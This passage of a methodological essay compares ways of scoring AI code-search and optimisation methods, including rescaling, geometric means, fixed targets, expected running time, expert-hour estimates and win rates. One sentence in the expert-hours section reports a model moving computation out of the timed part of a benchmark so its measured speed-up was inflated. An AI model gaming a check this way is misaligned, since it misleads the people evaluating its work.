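The rescaling rule also varies by task. If the statistical optimiser doesn't improve on the starting data, the scale is based on the spread of that data. If the optimum is known, the rescaled score rises linearly from 0.6 to 1. Molecule-design tasks use a fixed upper reference instead of the optimiser, which is 1 for most tasks and 0.58 for Median1.

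That last choice affects a close result. In a five-task comparison, GPT-6 Astra averaged 0.591 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash averaged 0.584. DeepSeek led by 0.181 on Median1, one of the five tasks. With an upper reference of 1, that lead would have been at most 0.105, provided no run passed 0.58, where the score is capped. Astra's overall lead would then have been about three times as large.

### Scaling by the results themselves

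When a task has no natural floor or published record, a benchmark can take both anchors from its own results. Xie, Wan and Chen (2026), in *RECOB*, compare ten optimisation methods on 14 tasks built from real experiments in chemistry and materials science. A model fitted to the laboratory data answers each query, and every method gets 110 queries in each of 20 trials. If $z$ is the best value a run found, its score is

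$$\max\left\{0,\ \frac{z_{\text{best}}-z}{z_{\text{best}}-z_{\text{worst}}}\right\},$$

where $z_{\text{best}}$ and $z_{\text{worst}}$ are the best and worst values that any method obtained in any trial. Lower is better. The leading method, HEBO, averaged 0.062 and random search 0.200.

This scale needs no outside knowledge, but one method's bad experiment can change the scores of all the others. Suppose the best yield on a task is 90 per cent, the worst is 40, and a method's best is 80. The method is 10 points below the best on a range of 50, so it scores 10/50, or 0.2. If a new method then tries a recipe that yields nothing, the first method's score changes to 10/90, or 0.11. Xie and colleagues avoid this within their study by fixing the pool of results before they compute the scores. A later study has to keep the old endpoints or recalculate every score.

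A similar rule applied to the nine mathematical problems shows that such changes can alter a ranking. On each problem, the best of the three $20 methods scores 1, the worst scores 0, and the third scores in proportion to where its result falls between them. Excluding the two problems on which all three tie, sequential sampling averages 0.69 and ShinkaEvolve 0.65. On this scale, a lead of 36 spheres in the kissing problem and a lead of 0.0002 in the Erdős problem both count as one point.

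If the comparison also includes OpenEvolve's results on two of the problems, 348 spheres and a packing of 2.541, these become the new worst scores. ShinkaEvolve's rescaled score for its 402 spheres rises from 0 to 0.6, and its average rises to 0.73. Sequential sampling stays at 0.69. Adding a weak fourth method has reversed the order of the top two, although their own results are unchanged.

### Arithmetic and geometric means

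Computer engineers had a related problem when they compared machines by running time. Suppose machine A takes 1 second on one program and 10 seconds on another, while machine B takes 10 seconds on the first and 1 second on the second. Dividing by A's times gives A an average of 1 and B an average of $(10+0.1)/2 = 5.05$, so B looks about five times slower. Dividing by B's times instead makes A look about five times slower.

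Fleming and Wallace, in *How Not to Lie with Statistics* (1986), warned that the arithmetic mean of such ratios leads to mistaken conclusions and recommended the geometric mean. The geometric mean of $n$ ratios is the $n$-th root of their product. For B's ratios it is $\sqrt{10\times 0.1}=1$, so the machines tie regardless of which is the reference. In general, changing the reference multiplies every method's geometric mean by the same factor, so the order and relative differences stay the same.

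In the nine-problem table, the ranking of ShinkaEvolve and independent sampling by arithmetic mean depends on whose scores are used as the reference. In each case, the other system comes out slightly ahead, with a mean of 1.0007. Their geometric means agree to four decimal places.

*Evaluación y modelado del rendimiento de los sistemas informáticos* (2025), a Spanish-language text on computer performance, has an example with larger differences. Two machines have geometric means of 9.60 and 9.59 over twelve test programs. The second machine is 5 per cent ahead on the arithmetic mean, but the first is 6 per cent ahead on the harmonic mean, which gives more weight to low ratios.

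All methods must still share one reference. *One Mean Can't Rule Them All* (2026) describes what can happen when researchers divide each processor design's multicore result by its own single-core result. A design that is faster in both tests can score lower, because its multicore result is compared with a better single-core result. A search method that starts with an unusually good program would be penalised in the same way if a benchmark divided its final score by its own first score.

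There is also a theoretical argument for the geometric mean. *Scrambled Multiply-with-Carry Pseudorandom Number Generators* (2026) ranks random-number generators by several quality measures. It requires that the ranking not depend on how each measure is normalised, and that the comparison of two generators depend only on their own figures. A theorem from social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences, shows that such requirements essentially lead to a weighted geometric mean. The theorem does not determine the weights, and it applies only if a 10 per cent gain on one measure is as good as a 10 per cent gain on another, which is uncertain for optimisation tasks.

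The kissing number problem still dominates the comparison under the geometric mean. It accounts for about 84 per cent of sequential sampling's lead over ShinkaEvolve when the lead is measured in logarithms, slightly more than its share under the arithmetic mean.

When tasks share a unit, the geometric mean can hide differences that matter to a user. If one program takes 1 second and another takes 10, halving either time improves the geometric mean equally, even though the first change saves half a second and the second saves five. A user who runs both programs equally often should look at the total time, but radii and spheres can't be added together in this way.

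The geometric mean also needs positive scores with a true zero. A single score of 0 makes the product 0, and Zhang gives every invalid answer a 0. Of the 17 combinations of model, effort setting and tools in Zhang's results, only three produced a valid answer to every problem, so the other 14 would all have a geometric mean of 0.

Negative scores cause similar trouble. Some tasks in *Frontier-Eng* report a structure's weight as a negative number so that higher is better. Before taking ratios for one of its secondary measures, the benchmark shifts each score:

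$$\tilde{s}=s-s_{\min}+1,$$

where $s_{\min}$ is the worst score any method achieved on that task. The added 1 is in the task's own unit, so the unit affects the result. Suppose two trusses weigh 5,000 and 5,100 kilograms. Their shifted scores are 101 and 1, and the lighter truss looks 101 times as good. In tonnes, the shifted scores are 1.1 and 1.

Very small scores are awkward too, because dividing by them produces enormous ratios. *Budget-Aware LLM Discovery via Cost-Calibrated Frontier Utility* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a search method that measures its relative progress. The method divides each gain by the larger of the old and new scores' absolute values, or by 1 if both are smaller than 1. In the latter case, the result is just the raw difference, still in the original unit.

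### The case for fixed anchors

The table below compares the three $20 methods under several of these rules. The last two rows leave out the two tied problems.

| Rule | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio to AlphaEvolve, arithmetic mean | 0.955 | 0.953 | 0.964 |
| The same without the kissing number | 0.990 | 0.980 | 0.992 |
| Ratio to AlphaEvolve, geometric mean | 0.949 | 0.949 | 0.960 |
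| Position between worst and best of the three methods | 0.65 | 0.36 | 0.69 |
| The same with OpenEvolve's two results included | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.69 |

Sequential sampling leads in the first three rows, which all use a fixed outside reference. Its average lead over ShinkaEvolve is still about 0.008 if later values for the nine problems, such as the 604 spheres found on EinsteinArena, replace AlphaEvolve's scores as the reference. This is some evidence that published anchors give stable results, at least when records change by small percentages. The ranking is less stable when the anchors come from the systems being compared.

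Fixed anchors also let researchers score a new method without rerunning the old ones, and earlier scores stay valid. They preserve the size of each win, which a ranking by finishing position would discard. A well-chosen floor makes the scores easier to interpret. In the results of Huai and colleagues, random search reaches 62.6 per cent of the published results on average, but its average position between baseline and published result is −0.034, slightly worse than the baseline.

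Anchors go out of date. Zhang describes a problem about dividing whole numbers into eight groups, where a construction with 5,286 elements scores 1.049 against a historical reference of 5,041 but 0.986 against the current reference of 5,362. Zhang therefore freezes the references within each version of the benchmark, and a score means little without the version.

*Frontier-Eng* argues against rescaling as a main measure. Its raw scores include data rates, schedule lengths and masses, which it says no single normalisation can put on one absolute scale "without strong assumptions". It instead ranks the methods on each task and averages the ranks.

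The objection is right about averages over unlike tasks, because averaging rescaled scores assumes that a step of 0.1 is worth the same on every task, and the raw scores can't confirm this. The objection is much weaker for a single task, where the rescaled score only describes a solution's position relative to two anchors, a simple solution and the best known one. Benchmark designers can publish these scores for each task and report an average only with a check that the ranking of systems stays the same under other reasonable anchors.

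Linear rescaling doesn't change how difficulty varies with score, so even on a single task, equal gains on the new scale can take very different amounts of effort.

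## Measuring the effort needed to reach a target

Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring effort directly. In a fixed-target comparison, they choose a score, such as the old circle-packing record of 2.634, and record how much each method spends to reach it. The nine-problem comparison is instead a fixed-budget comparison, which records the score each method reaches with a budget of $20. On a graph of the best score so far against spending, a fixed target is a horizontal line and a fixed budget is a vertical one.

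### The case for fixed targets

COCO is a platform for testing numerical optimisation algorithms, which look for the numbers that give a formula its lowest value. The algorithm can't see the formula and learns about it only by trying numbers. In *COCO*, Hansen, Auger and colleagues (2016) measure an algorithm by the number of tries, or evaluations, it needs to reach a target value. They argue that this is the only available measure with a general and quantitative meaning.

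The effort an algorithm needs to reach a target is easier to interpret than the value it reaches, because effort has a true zero. If algorithm A needs 100 evaluations to reach a target and algorithm B needs 300, A is three times as fast, whether the score is a length or a count of spheres. Reaching half the value another algorithm reached doesn't show how much better an algorithm is, because halving a value can be easy or hard.

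The measured effort also stays the same under an order-preserving rescaling, provided we rescale the target too. Suppose a circle-packing run first reaches a target of 2.634 with its 300th program. If we score packings by $-\log_{10}$ of their shortfall from the best known value, as in the first section, the target becomes 2.70, and the run still reaches it with its 300th program. The same rescaling would change the size of the difference between two scores at a fixed budget.

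This holds for any finished run. But a search that uses the size of the scores to pick parents, as ShinkaEvolve's median-based rule does, may proceed differently if it receives the rescaled scores. Hansen and colleagues therefore make the claim only for algorithms that behave the same after rescaling, such as those that only check which of two values is better.

"Three times faster" applies to one target. A method that reaches 2.6 quickly may be slow to reach 2.634, or may never get there.

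### Runs that fail

A run that never reaches the target has no running time. We know only that it would have needed more than it spent. Leaving failed runs out would flatter a method that rarely succeeds, so COCO adds their cost to that of the successful ones:

$$\text{expected running time}=\frac{\text{evaluations spent in all runs before reaching the target}}{\text{number of successful runs}}.$$

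Suppose a method makes five runs with a limit of 500 programs each. Three reach the target, after 100, 200 and 300 programs, and the other two use all 500 without reaching it. The total is 1,600 programs for three successes, so the expected running time is about 533 programs, although the successful runs average only 200.

The formula describes a user who restarts the method until it succeeds. If each run succeeds with probability $p$, this user can expect $(1-p)/p$ failures before the first success. The expected running time is then

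$$E[T_{\text{success}}]+\frac{1-p}{p}\,E[T_{\text{failure}}],$$

where the two terms in $T$ are the average lengths of successful and failed runs. In the example, $p$ is 0.6 and the sum is $200 + 0.667 \times 500$, which is again about 533.

The same formula can estimate how much money the hints in ShinkaEvolve's circle-packing prompt save. The hints raised the number of runs that reached 2.63598 from one in three to all three. If each run could spend $20, the expected cost of reaching that score is at most $20 with the hints and between $40 and $60 without them. But six runs are weak evidence, because even if the hints made no difference, the four successes would include all three hinted runs one time in five. Hansen and colleagues warn that even 4 successes in 15 runs against 0 in 15 is not statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

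The result also depends on when a failing run stops. For example, if a method is equally likely to succeed after 100 programs or get stuck for good, its expected running time is 600 programs when stuck runs stop at 500, but 300 when they stop at 200. Hansen and colleagues note that this dependence is a fault if stopping is a minor detail of the implementation, and a merit if the stopping rule is part of the method.

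When no run succeeds, the formula divides by zero. None of the three $20 methods found 592 spheres in eleven dimensions, so that target can't distinguish between them. A target of 430 spheres can, because both simple methods passed it and ShinkaEvolve did not.

### Many targets on one curve

COCO sets many targets for each task, from easy to hard, and a single run gives a running time for every target it reaches. A curve then shows the share of all targets, including those it never reaches, that an algorithm has reached after each number of evaluations. In one of Hansen and colleagues' examples, random search on a simple bowl-shaped function of five variables reaches almost 20 per cent of the targets within 5,000 evaluations. When the number of evaluations is plotted on a logarithmic axis, the horizontal distance between two algorithms' curves shows how many times faster one of them is.

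The spacing of the targets brings back part of the problem with scales. That example has 51 targets, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 100 above the lowest possible value down to $10^{-8}$ above it. An algorithm that gets within 2 of the lowest value reaches nine of them, or 18 per cent. If the 51 targets were spaced evenly on an ordinary scale, it would reach 50, or 98 per cent. The spacing doesn't change the effort needed to reach any one target, so it doesn't affect a statement such as "three times faster to reach 2".

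One objection is that targets are arbitrary, and the choice of target can change a result. In the nine-problem comparison, the records from before AlphaEvolve are natural targets, and ShinkaEvolve and sequential sampling each reach four of them for $20. If AlphaEvolve's own scores are the targets, sequential sampling still reaches four, but ShinkaEvolve reaches only three because its result on the second autocorrelation inequality falls between the earlier record and AlphaEvolve's score. Independent sampling reaches two with either set of targets.

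Hansen and colleagues reply that somebody has to judge what a score means. The benchmark's designer can do this once by fixing targets, so that readers don't each have to interpret raw scores, usually without the knowledge needed. They also offer a way to derive targets from budgets, which are easier to choose sensibly. For each budget, the target is the easiest value that a reference algorithm needs, on average, more than that budget to reach. Any algorithm that reaches the target within the budget has beaten the reference. The targets depend on the reference algorithm, much as rescaled scores depend on their anchors.

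### The chance of matching a rival's score

A rival's score can serve as the target too. Gideoni and colleagues estimate how likely each simple method is to match or beat ShinkaEvolve for the same money. Suppose independent sampling has produced $n$ programs, of which $c$ match or beat the rival's score, and the budget pays for $k$ programs. If we draw $k$ of the $n$ programs at random, the chance that at least one is good enough is

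$$1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

Here $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ programs from $n$. The fraction is the chance that all $k$ come from the $n-c$ programs that fall short. Researchers who test code-writing models call this formula pass@k.

Take $n = 2000$, $c = 10$ and $k = 200$. The draw leaves out 1,800 of the 2,000 programs, so it misses any particular good program with probability 0.9. The chance that it misses all ten is

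$$\frac{1800}{2000}\times\frac{1799}{1999}\times\cdots\times\frac{1791}{1991}\approx 0.348,$$

so the chance of a match is about 0.652. One program in 200 is good enough, which gives an expected running time of 200 programs. Yet a budget of 200 programs still fails about one time in three. A budget of 134 gives an even chance, and a 90 per cent chance takes about 411.

Gideoni and colleagues repeat the calculation for budgets up to $20. At each budget, the target is the best score ShinkaEvolve had reached after spending that much, and $k$ is the number of programs the budget buys at their average price. The formula doesn't fit sequential sampling, because each program depends on earlier ones. For that method, they put six recorded trials of ten generations each in random order and go through them one generation at a time until the budget is spent.

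Averaged over the nine problems, both simple methods compare well with ShinkaEvolve at every budget, and sequential sampling generally outperforms it. Comparing them at every budget gives stronger evidence than comparing them only at $20, because it shows that the result doesn't depend on that one budget. The probabilities fall at first because ShinkaEvolve edits existing files and starts slowly, which makes its earliest scores easy to match.

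The estimate has two limitations. It counts a tie as a match, which helps the simple methods on the uncertainty inequality and the distance ratio, where all three tied. The target for each problem also comes from a single ShinkaEvolve run.

The formula gives a probability of exactly 0 when no recorded program reaches the target. On the first autocorrelation inequality, the best program from independent sampling scored 1.529, which is worse than ShinkaEvolve's 1.522, so the estimate at $20 is 0. The true chance may well be higher. If one program in 1,000 could match a target, a sample of 2,000 would contain no such program about 14 per cent of the time. The formula would then give 0, even though a budget of 200 programs would succeed about 18 per cent of the time.

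### Human results as targets

Human competitors' scores are less arbitrary targets than ones a designer makes up, because people achieved them on the same task. Gideoni and colleagues used ten competitions from MLE-bench, a benchmark built from Kaggle's machine-learning competitions, to compare their simple methods with AIDE, a more elaborate search method designed for such competitions. Each method used Gemini 2.5 Pro and had 24 hours and one graphics processor per competition. The table shows in how many competitions each method reached the human score in the first column.

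| Target | AIDE | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median competitor | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| Bronze medal | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Silver medal | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Gold medal | 2 | 2 | 2 |

AIDE and sequential sampling tie at the median, bronze and gold, but sequential sampling leads five to three at silver. A paper that reported only one medal level would therefore show either a tie or a clear winner, depending on the level it chose.

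Sequential sampling's lead at silver comes partly from how the human scores were spaced. Both methods won medals in the same three competitions, and each won two more where the other won none. Sequential sampling won its other two medals on English text, where the cut-offs for bronze and silver are 0.990 and 0.991, and on toxic comments, where both are 0.986. A method that earned bronze in either was almost certain to earn silver. AIDE won its other two on Russian text, where it scored 0.9756 against cut-offs of 0.975 and 0.982, and on identifying authors, where lower is better and it scored 0.2883 against cut-offs of 0.293 and 0.269. Both scores were enough for bronze but well short of silver.

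### Expert hours as a common unit

A medal shows how a result ranks among people's results, but not how much work the result would take. Several organisations instead ask how long an expert would need to reach the same score. In principle, this puts scores with unrelated units on one scale.

METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, released RE-Bench in 2024. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) uses seven RE-Bench tasks, all in machine-learning research, together with many shorter software tasks. It rates each RE-Bench task at eight hours. The target is the average score of people who worked on the task for seven to nine hours, and an AI system passes if it reaches that score.

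These passes and failures, along with those on the other tasks, go into the model

$$P(\text{success})=\sigma\big(\beta(\log h-\log t)\big),$$

where $t$ is the time a task takes people, $\sigma$ is the S-shaped function from ShinkaEvolve's parent rule, and $h$ and $\beta$ are fitted for each system. At $t = h$ the chance of success is one half, so $h$ is called the system's 50 per cent time horizon. For OpenAI's o3, one of the strongest models of early 2025, it was about 110 minutes. METR still updates these estimates on the page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

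Turning a continuous score into a pass or fail discards a lot of information. A system just below the eight-hour average gets the same result as one that made no progress, and a system far above it gets no extra credit.

Anthropic preserves more of the information in a score by estimating the expert time needed to reach several different scores on the same task. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a February 2026 document reporting its tests of the model, includes a task to speed up kernels, the small programs that do the heavy arithmetic in AI models. Anthropic estimates that a 4-fold speed-up represents about 1 hour of human effort, a 200-fold speed-up about 8 hours and a 300-fold speed-up about 40 hours.

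On these estimates, an expert needs 7 hours to go from a 4-fold to a 200-fold speedup and another 32 hours to reach 300-fold. Each further 1 per cent of speed takes about a minute in the first stretch and about 47 minutes in the second, an increase in difficulty that raw scores hide.

Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 gives estimates of how long an expert would need to reach the listed target on each of five tasks. Each estimate applies only to that target.

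| Task (score) | Target and estimated expert time | Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernels (best speed-up) | 4× = 1 hour; 200× = 8 hours; 300× = 40 hours | 399× | 431× |
| Training a small language model (average speed-up) | over 4× = 4–8 hours | 60.8× | 69.6× |
| Forecasting a time series (squared error, lower is better) | under 5.3 = 40 hours | 4.55 | 4.51 |
| Training a simulated four-legged robot (highest score) | over 12 = 4 hours | 30.87 | 29.54 |
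| Writing a compiler (share of complex tests passed) | 90% = 40 hours | 77.2% | 85.3% |

Although both scores are speed-ups, a 4-fold gain stands for one hour on kernels and for four to eight hours on language-model training.

Scores above the highest target cannot be converted into hours of effort. Mythos 5 speeds up language-model training by about 17 times as much as the target requires, but from the card's estimate we can conclude only that this result represents more than four to eight hours of effort. Anthropic did not run these tasks for the later Claude Mythos 5.1 because recent models had passed the best human results on many of them.

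The estimates also describe a model together with its scaffold, the software that supplies its tools and manages its attempts. On kernels, Opus 4.6 reached a 190-fold speedup with Anthropic's standard scaffold, which is below the 8-hour target, and a 427-fold speedup with an experimental one, which is above the 40-hour target. These figures are the best of many trials, so they don't show what a typical attempt would achieve.

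A target measures effort only if reaching it requires the intended work. In the language-model training task, Mythos Preview found a function that ran outside the timed part of the program and moved the computation into it, so the timer measured almost none of the work. Anthropic excluded such trials from the final scores.

For records like AlphaEvolve's, there is usually no such list of expert times. METR (2026) considers it difficult to measure AI contributions to frontier optimisation problems against human effort, and adds that reports of these contributions favour successes. METR has tried to do so for the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans* reports that METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and had Opus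 4.6 estimate the effort behind each improvement. Both approaches gave about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500, for each 1 per cent improvement in speed.

METR calls the figure very uncertain. Using a single price per percentage point also assumes that early and late gains take similar effort, which Anthropic's estimates contradict for the kernel task. The interviews did show that most of the time went into ideas that failed. An estimate based only on the ideas that worked would therefore be far too low, just as expected running time would be too low if it left out failed runs.

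### Choosing the unit of cost

Effort has a true zero, but it can be measured in several units, and a method that uses little by one measure may use a lot by another. COCO counts evaluations because computing time depends on the machine, the programming language and the programmer's skill. Counting evaluations works well when they account for most of the effort. In evolutionary code search, the language model's fees can matter more, and programs differ in how many tokens they require.

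Gideoni and colleagues compare effort in dollars, programs and elapsed time. Each program costs slightly less with ShinkaEvolve, so the simple methods' chances of matching it at the end are slightly lower when the budget is measured in programs instead of dollars. The simple methods are much faster because they can run many programs at once. They took one to three hours per problem, while ShinkaEvolve took about ten.

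Anthropic's language-model training task shows why computing time is a risky unit for measuring effort. Earlier tests ran on whatever type of processor was available. When Anthropic repeated them on one fixed type in June 2026, the measured speed-up for Claude Opus 4.7 rose from 34.8-fold to 50.7-fold, while that for Claude Opus 4.5 hardly changed.

The number of hours a task takes depends on which experts do it. Kwa and colleagues gave some of METR's own software problems both to contractors and to the people who maintain the code, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. AI systems did about as well as the contractors' times predicted, but worse than the maintainers' times predicted. Tasks that took humans the same time also varied widely in difficulty for AI systems.

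## Counting which candidate wins more often

In a pairwise comparison, researchers check which of two methods got the better result on each task and count the wins. They don't need a target for every task, as they would to measure effort, or estimates of expert time, which exist for only a few tasks.

### Why the scale drops out

Two of the nine problems show how this works. In the kissing problem, sequential sampling found 438 spheres and ShinkaEvolve found 402. In the Heilbronn problem, where a larger area is better, sequential sampling scored 0.0365 and ShinkaEvolve scored 0.0356. Sequential sampling's lead of 36 in the kissing problem is 40,000 times its lead of 0.0009 in the Heilbronn problem.

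Taking base-10 logarithms changes the kissing scores to 2.641 and 2.604 and the Heilbronn scores to −1.438 and −1.449. The leads are now 0.037 and 0.011, so the first is only about three times the second. An average of the two leads therefore depends heavily on whether we take logarithms. Sequential sampling wins both problems on either scale, so the count of wins stays the same.

Applying an order-preserving rescaling $g$ to a task's scores doesn't change the count of wins, since $g(a) > g(b)$ exactly when $a > b$. The rescaling can differ between tasks. Units, floors and references therefore have no effect on the count, and a new world record leaves earlier comparisons unchanged. Clipping can change the count because it can turn a win into a tie.

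Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, makes a similar case for programs that learn to sort examples into classes. He argues that averaging results from different data sets is meaningless if the results aren't comparable, but that counting wins doesn't require them to be. *Adjusted Win Ratio with Stratification* (2019) notes that the probability of winning is defined even when differences and sums of scores have no meaning. Researchers can therefore count wins even when the scores are only ordinal. However, a narrow win counts as much as a large one.

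### Four quantities called a win rate

Papers use "win rate" and similar terms for at least four quantities, and they can favour different methods.

| Quantity | Definition | Runs needed on each task |
|---|---|---|
| Head-to-head win rate | Share of tasks on which A's result beats B's | One per method |
| Probability of improvement | Chance that a random run of A beats a random run of B on the same task | Preferably several per method |
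| Best-of-$k$ win rate | Chance that the best of $k$ runs of A beats the best of $k$ runs of B | At least $k$ per method, preferably many more |
| Win rate over baseline | Share of tasks on which A improves on the starting program | One, with no opponent |

An example from Gideoni and colleagues shows how the second and third can disagree. One program always answers 20 per cent of test questions correctly. Another scores 12 per cent with probability 0.9 and 100 per cent with probability 0.1. In a single comparison, the steady program has a 90 per cent chance of winning. But if we run each program seven times and keep its best result, the erratic one wins with probability $1 - 0.9^7 = 0.52$. With twenty runs each, that probability rises to 0.88.

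The rankings of real search methods can change in the same way. *Evolution or Illusion?* (2026) compares three evolutionary search strategies on five optimisation tasks, using forty runs of 200 iterations. On one task, the strategy that was worst with a single run was best with forty. Someone who can run a search only once should therefore choose a different strategy from someone who can run it forty times and needs only one good solution.

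Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, point out that running a method $N$ times and keeping the best result is a different method. Evaluating it properly requires repeating the whole procedure. By this standard, forty runs of a strategy give only one independent result for "best of forty".

Comparing one method's best result with another's ordinary result is worse. The paper that introduced CURL, a game-playing algorithm, reported the highest of ten evaluations during training. When Agarwal and colleagues scored an earlier algorithm, DER, the same way, its scores were far higher than CURL's reported scores. DER also appeared to be the better algorithm under standard scoring.

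*Frontier-Eng* uses the win rate over baseline, which is the share of its 47 tasks on which a method finds a strictly better solution than the program it started from. Two methods can both score 100 per cent on this measure even if one beats the other on every task.

In the benchmark's own results, GLM-5 and GPT-OSS-120B were the most reliable of nine language models at improving on the starting program. But GPT-5.4 beat GPT-OSS-120B on 33 tasks, tied on one and lost on 13, according to the published rankings for each task. A user who wants some improvement on nearly every task might still choose GPT-OSS-120B.

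"Win rate" has another meaning when programs compete directly. In *CATArena* (Fu, Ding and colleagues, 2026), AI agents write programs that play Gomoku, chess, bridge and Texas hold'em against one another, so each program's win rate depends on how its opponents play. In circle packing, a rival can't change the sum of a method's radii, only whether that sum is enough to win. *CATArena* keeps numerical scores for its two optimisation tasks.

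### The probability of improvement

Search methods give different results each time they run, so a single comparison may go to the weaker method by luck. The probability of improvement deals with this by comparing every run of one method with every run of the other. If method X has $N$ runs on task $m$ and method Y has $K$, there are $NK$ comparisons. The definition from Agarwal and colleagues then amounts to

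$$p_m=\frac{W+\tfrac{1}{2}T}{NK},$$

where $W$ is the number of comparisons that X wins and $T$ the number that end in a tie. A win is worth one point and a tie half a point.

Suppose three circle-packing runs of X score 2.630, 2.634 and 2.636, and three of Y score 2.625, 2.634 and 2.635. X's first run beats one of Y's runs, for 1 point. Its second beats one and ties with another, for 1.5 points. Its third beats all three, for 3 points. The total is 5.5 points from nine comparisons, so the probability of improvement is 0.61.

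The total of 5.5 is also the Mann–Whitney $U$ statistic, which statisticians use to test whether one group tends to have higher values than another. Dividing it by the number of pairs gives the Vargha–Delaney $\hat{A}_{12}$, an effect size. The test shows how surprising the result would be if the methods were equally good, and the effect size shows how often one beats the other. *Uncertainty and Sensitivity Analyses Methods for Agent-Based Mathematical Models* (2019) explains that Vargha and Delaney extended an older measure for continuous data to any data that can be ranked. So their version also works for counts of spheres, where ties are common.

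Ranks give the same answer without comparing every pair. *Boosting API Recommendation with Implicit Feedback* (2020), which compares software tools over five runs each, uses the formula

$$\hat{A}_{12}=\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{R_1}{m}-\frac{m+1}{2}\right).$$

Here $m$ and $n$ are the numbers of runs of the first and second methods, and $R_1$ is the sum of the first method's ranks when all the runs are sorted from worst to best. In the example, the two runs tied at 2.634 share ranks 3 and 4, so each gets 3.5. X's runs have ranks 2, 3.5 and 6, which sum to 11.5, so $\hat{A}_{12} = (11.5/3 - 2)/3 = 0.61$.

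Three runs of each method are too few for a significance test. There are 20 ways to divide six ranks into two groups of three, and in two of them one group gets the three best ranks. Even if one method's worst run beats the other's best, a result that extreme would occur by chance one time in ten. With four runs each, it would occur one time in 35.

To combine $M$ tasks, Agarwal and colleagues average the probabilities:

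$$\bar{p}=\frac{p_1+p_2+\cdots+p_M}{M}.$$

The formula compares runs only within a task, so it never compares a radius with a number of spheres. A method with a 0.9 chance of winning on one task and a 0.3 chance on another averages 0.6.

Agarwal and colleagues applied this measure to published claims about Procgen, a set of 16 video-game tasks, using ten runs per task. The algorithm UCB-DrAC had been reported as better than another, PLR, but its chance of beating PLR was 40 to 50 per cent. For several other reported improvements, the chance was between 50 and 70 per cent. A table of average scores would not have shown how often the algorithm reported as better loses.

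#### Comparing runs by number

Gideoni and colleagues recommend the same measure, but the formula they print is different. It compares the first run of A only with the first run of B, the second only with the second, and so on. With $N$ runs of each method, the result is

$$\frac{w+\tfrac{1}{2}t}{N},$$

where $w$ and $t$ are the numbers of wins and ties for A in these $N$ comparisons. For the six packings above, it gives 2.5 points from three comparisons, or 0.83. But the numbering of runs is usually arbitrary. If we list Y's runs in the order 2.634, 2.635, 2.625, the result falls to 0.33.

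Averaged over all possible orders, the formula gives 0.61, the same as comparing every pair. So it is correct on average if the runs are in random order, but less precise because it uses only three of the nine available comparisons.

Comparing runs with the same number makes sense when the number refers to something the two methods share, such as a task or starting data. If each number stands for a task and each method has one run per task, this formula and the one from Agarwal and colleagues both give the head-to-head win rate, with ties counted as half.

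Gideoni and colleagues do use every combination of runs in a second formula, which compares one method with several others at once. This formula has a different problem with ties. They write that tied methods share the credit evenly, but the printed formula divides the credit by the number of rivals in the tie, without counting the method itself. In a tie between two methods, each would get full credit instead of half.

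### The count for the nine problems

Sequential sampling beats ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems: the first autocorrelation inequality, sums and differences of sets, Heilbronn triangles and the kissing number. It loses on three: the second autocorrelation inequality, Erdős's minimum overlap problem and circle packing. They tie on the uncertainty inequality and the distance ratio. The table shows how the result depends on the rule for ties.

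| First method against second | Wins, ties, losses | Ties count as success | Ties count half | Ties left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential sampling against ShinkaEvolve | 4, 2, 3 | 6/9 = 0.67 | 5/9 = 0.56 | 4/7 = 0.57 |
| Independent sampling against ShinkaEvolve | 2, 2, 5 | 4/9 = 0.44 | 3/9 = 0.33 | 2/7 = 0.29 |
| Sequential against independent sampling | 4, 3, 2 | 7/9 = 0.78 | 5.5/9 = 0.61 | 4/6 = 0.67 |

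Gideoni and colleagues use the first rule and report the share of problems on which a method matches or exceeds its rival. This suits their main claim, that simple methods are competitive with elaborate ones, because a tie supports it. But a high share doesn't show that a method is better, since a method compared with an exact copy of itself would score 100 per cent. By the same rule, ShinkaEvolve matches or exceeds sequential sampling on five of the nine problems, so both methods score above 50 per cent.

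Counting each tie as half a win avoids this. The two methods' win rates then always add up to 1, and a method compared with a copy of itself scores 0.5.

Leaving out ties limits the comparison to tasks where the methods' results differ, which can make a small advantage look larger. *Success-Odds* (2020) shows this for medical trials by comparing two ratios. One divides wins by losses, and the other first adds half the ties to each side. Sequential sampling has 4 wins, 2 losses and 3 ties against independent sampling, so the first ratio is 4/2 = 2.0 and the second is 5.5/3.5 = 1.57. The more ties there are, the more the first ratio can exaggerate the advantage.

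#### Could the difference be luck?

The sign test estimates how likely a count like this would be if the two methods were equally good and each task were like a coin toss. Demšar splits ties evenly because they are evidence that the methods are equal, which gives sequential sampling 5 of 9 against ShinkaEvolve. With nine tasks, one method must get at least five, so 5 to 4 is the closest possible result and is no evidence of a difference.

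With nine tasks, a method needs at least 8 wins to pass the test at the 5 per cent level. Two equal methods would split the wins 8 to 1 or wider about 4 per cent of the time, and 7 to 2 or wider about 18 per cent.

A non-significant result doesn't show that two methods are equal. A method with a true 70 per cent chance of winning each task would win at least 8 of 9 tasks only about one time in five. Demšar generally prefers the Wilcoxon signed-ranks test, which is stronger but ranks the sizes of the differences across tasks. When the same table contains counts of spheres and radii, those sizes depend on the units.

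Counting wins over more tasks gives stronger evidence. Gideoni and colleagues also compared the methods on ten programming-contest problems from the ALE-Bench benchmark, allowing each method 50 programs per problem. Both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of the ten. That still isn't enough to show a difference, because equally good methods would produce a split at least this uneven about 11 per cent of the time. When the nine mathematical problems are added, sequential sampling wins on 13 of 19, which is also short of the threshold.

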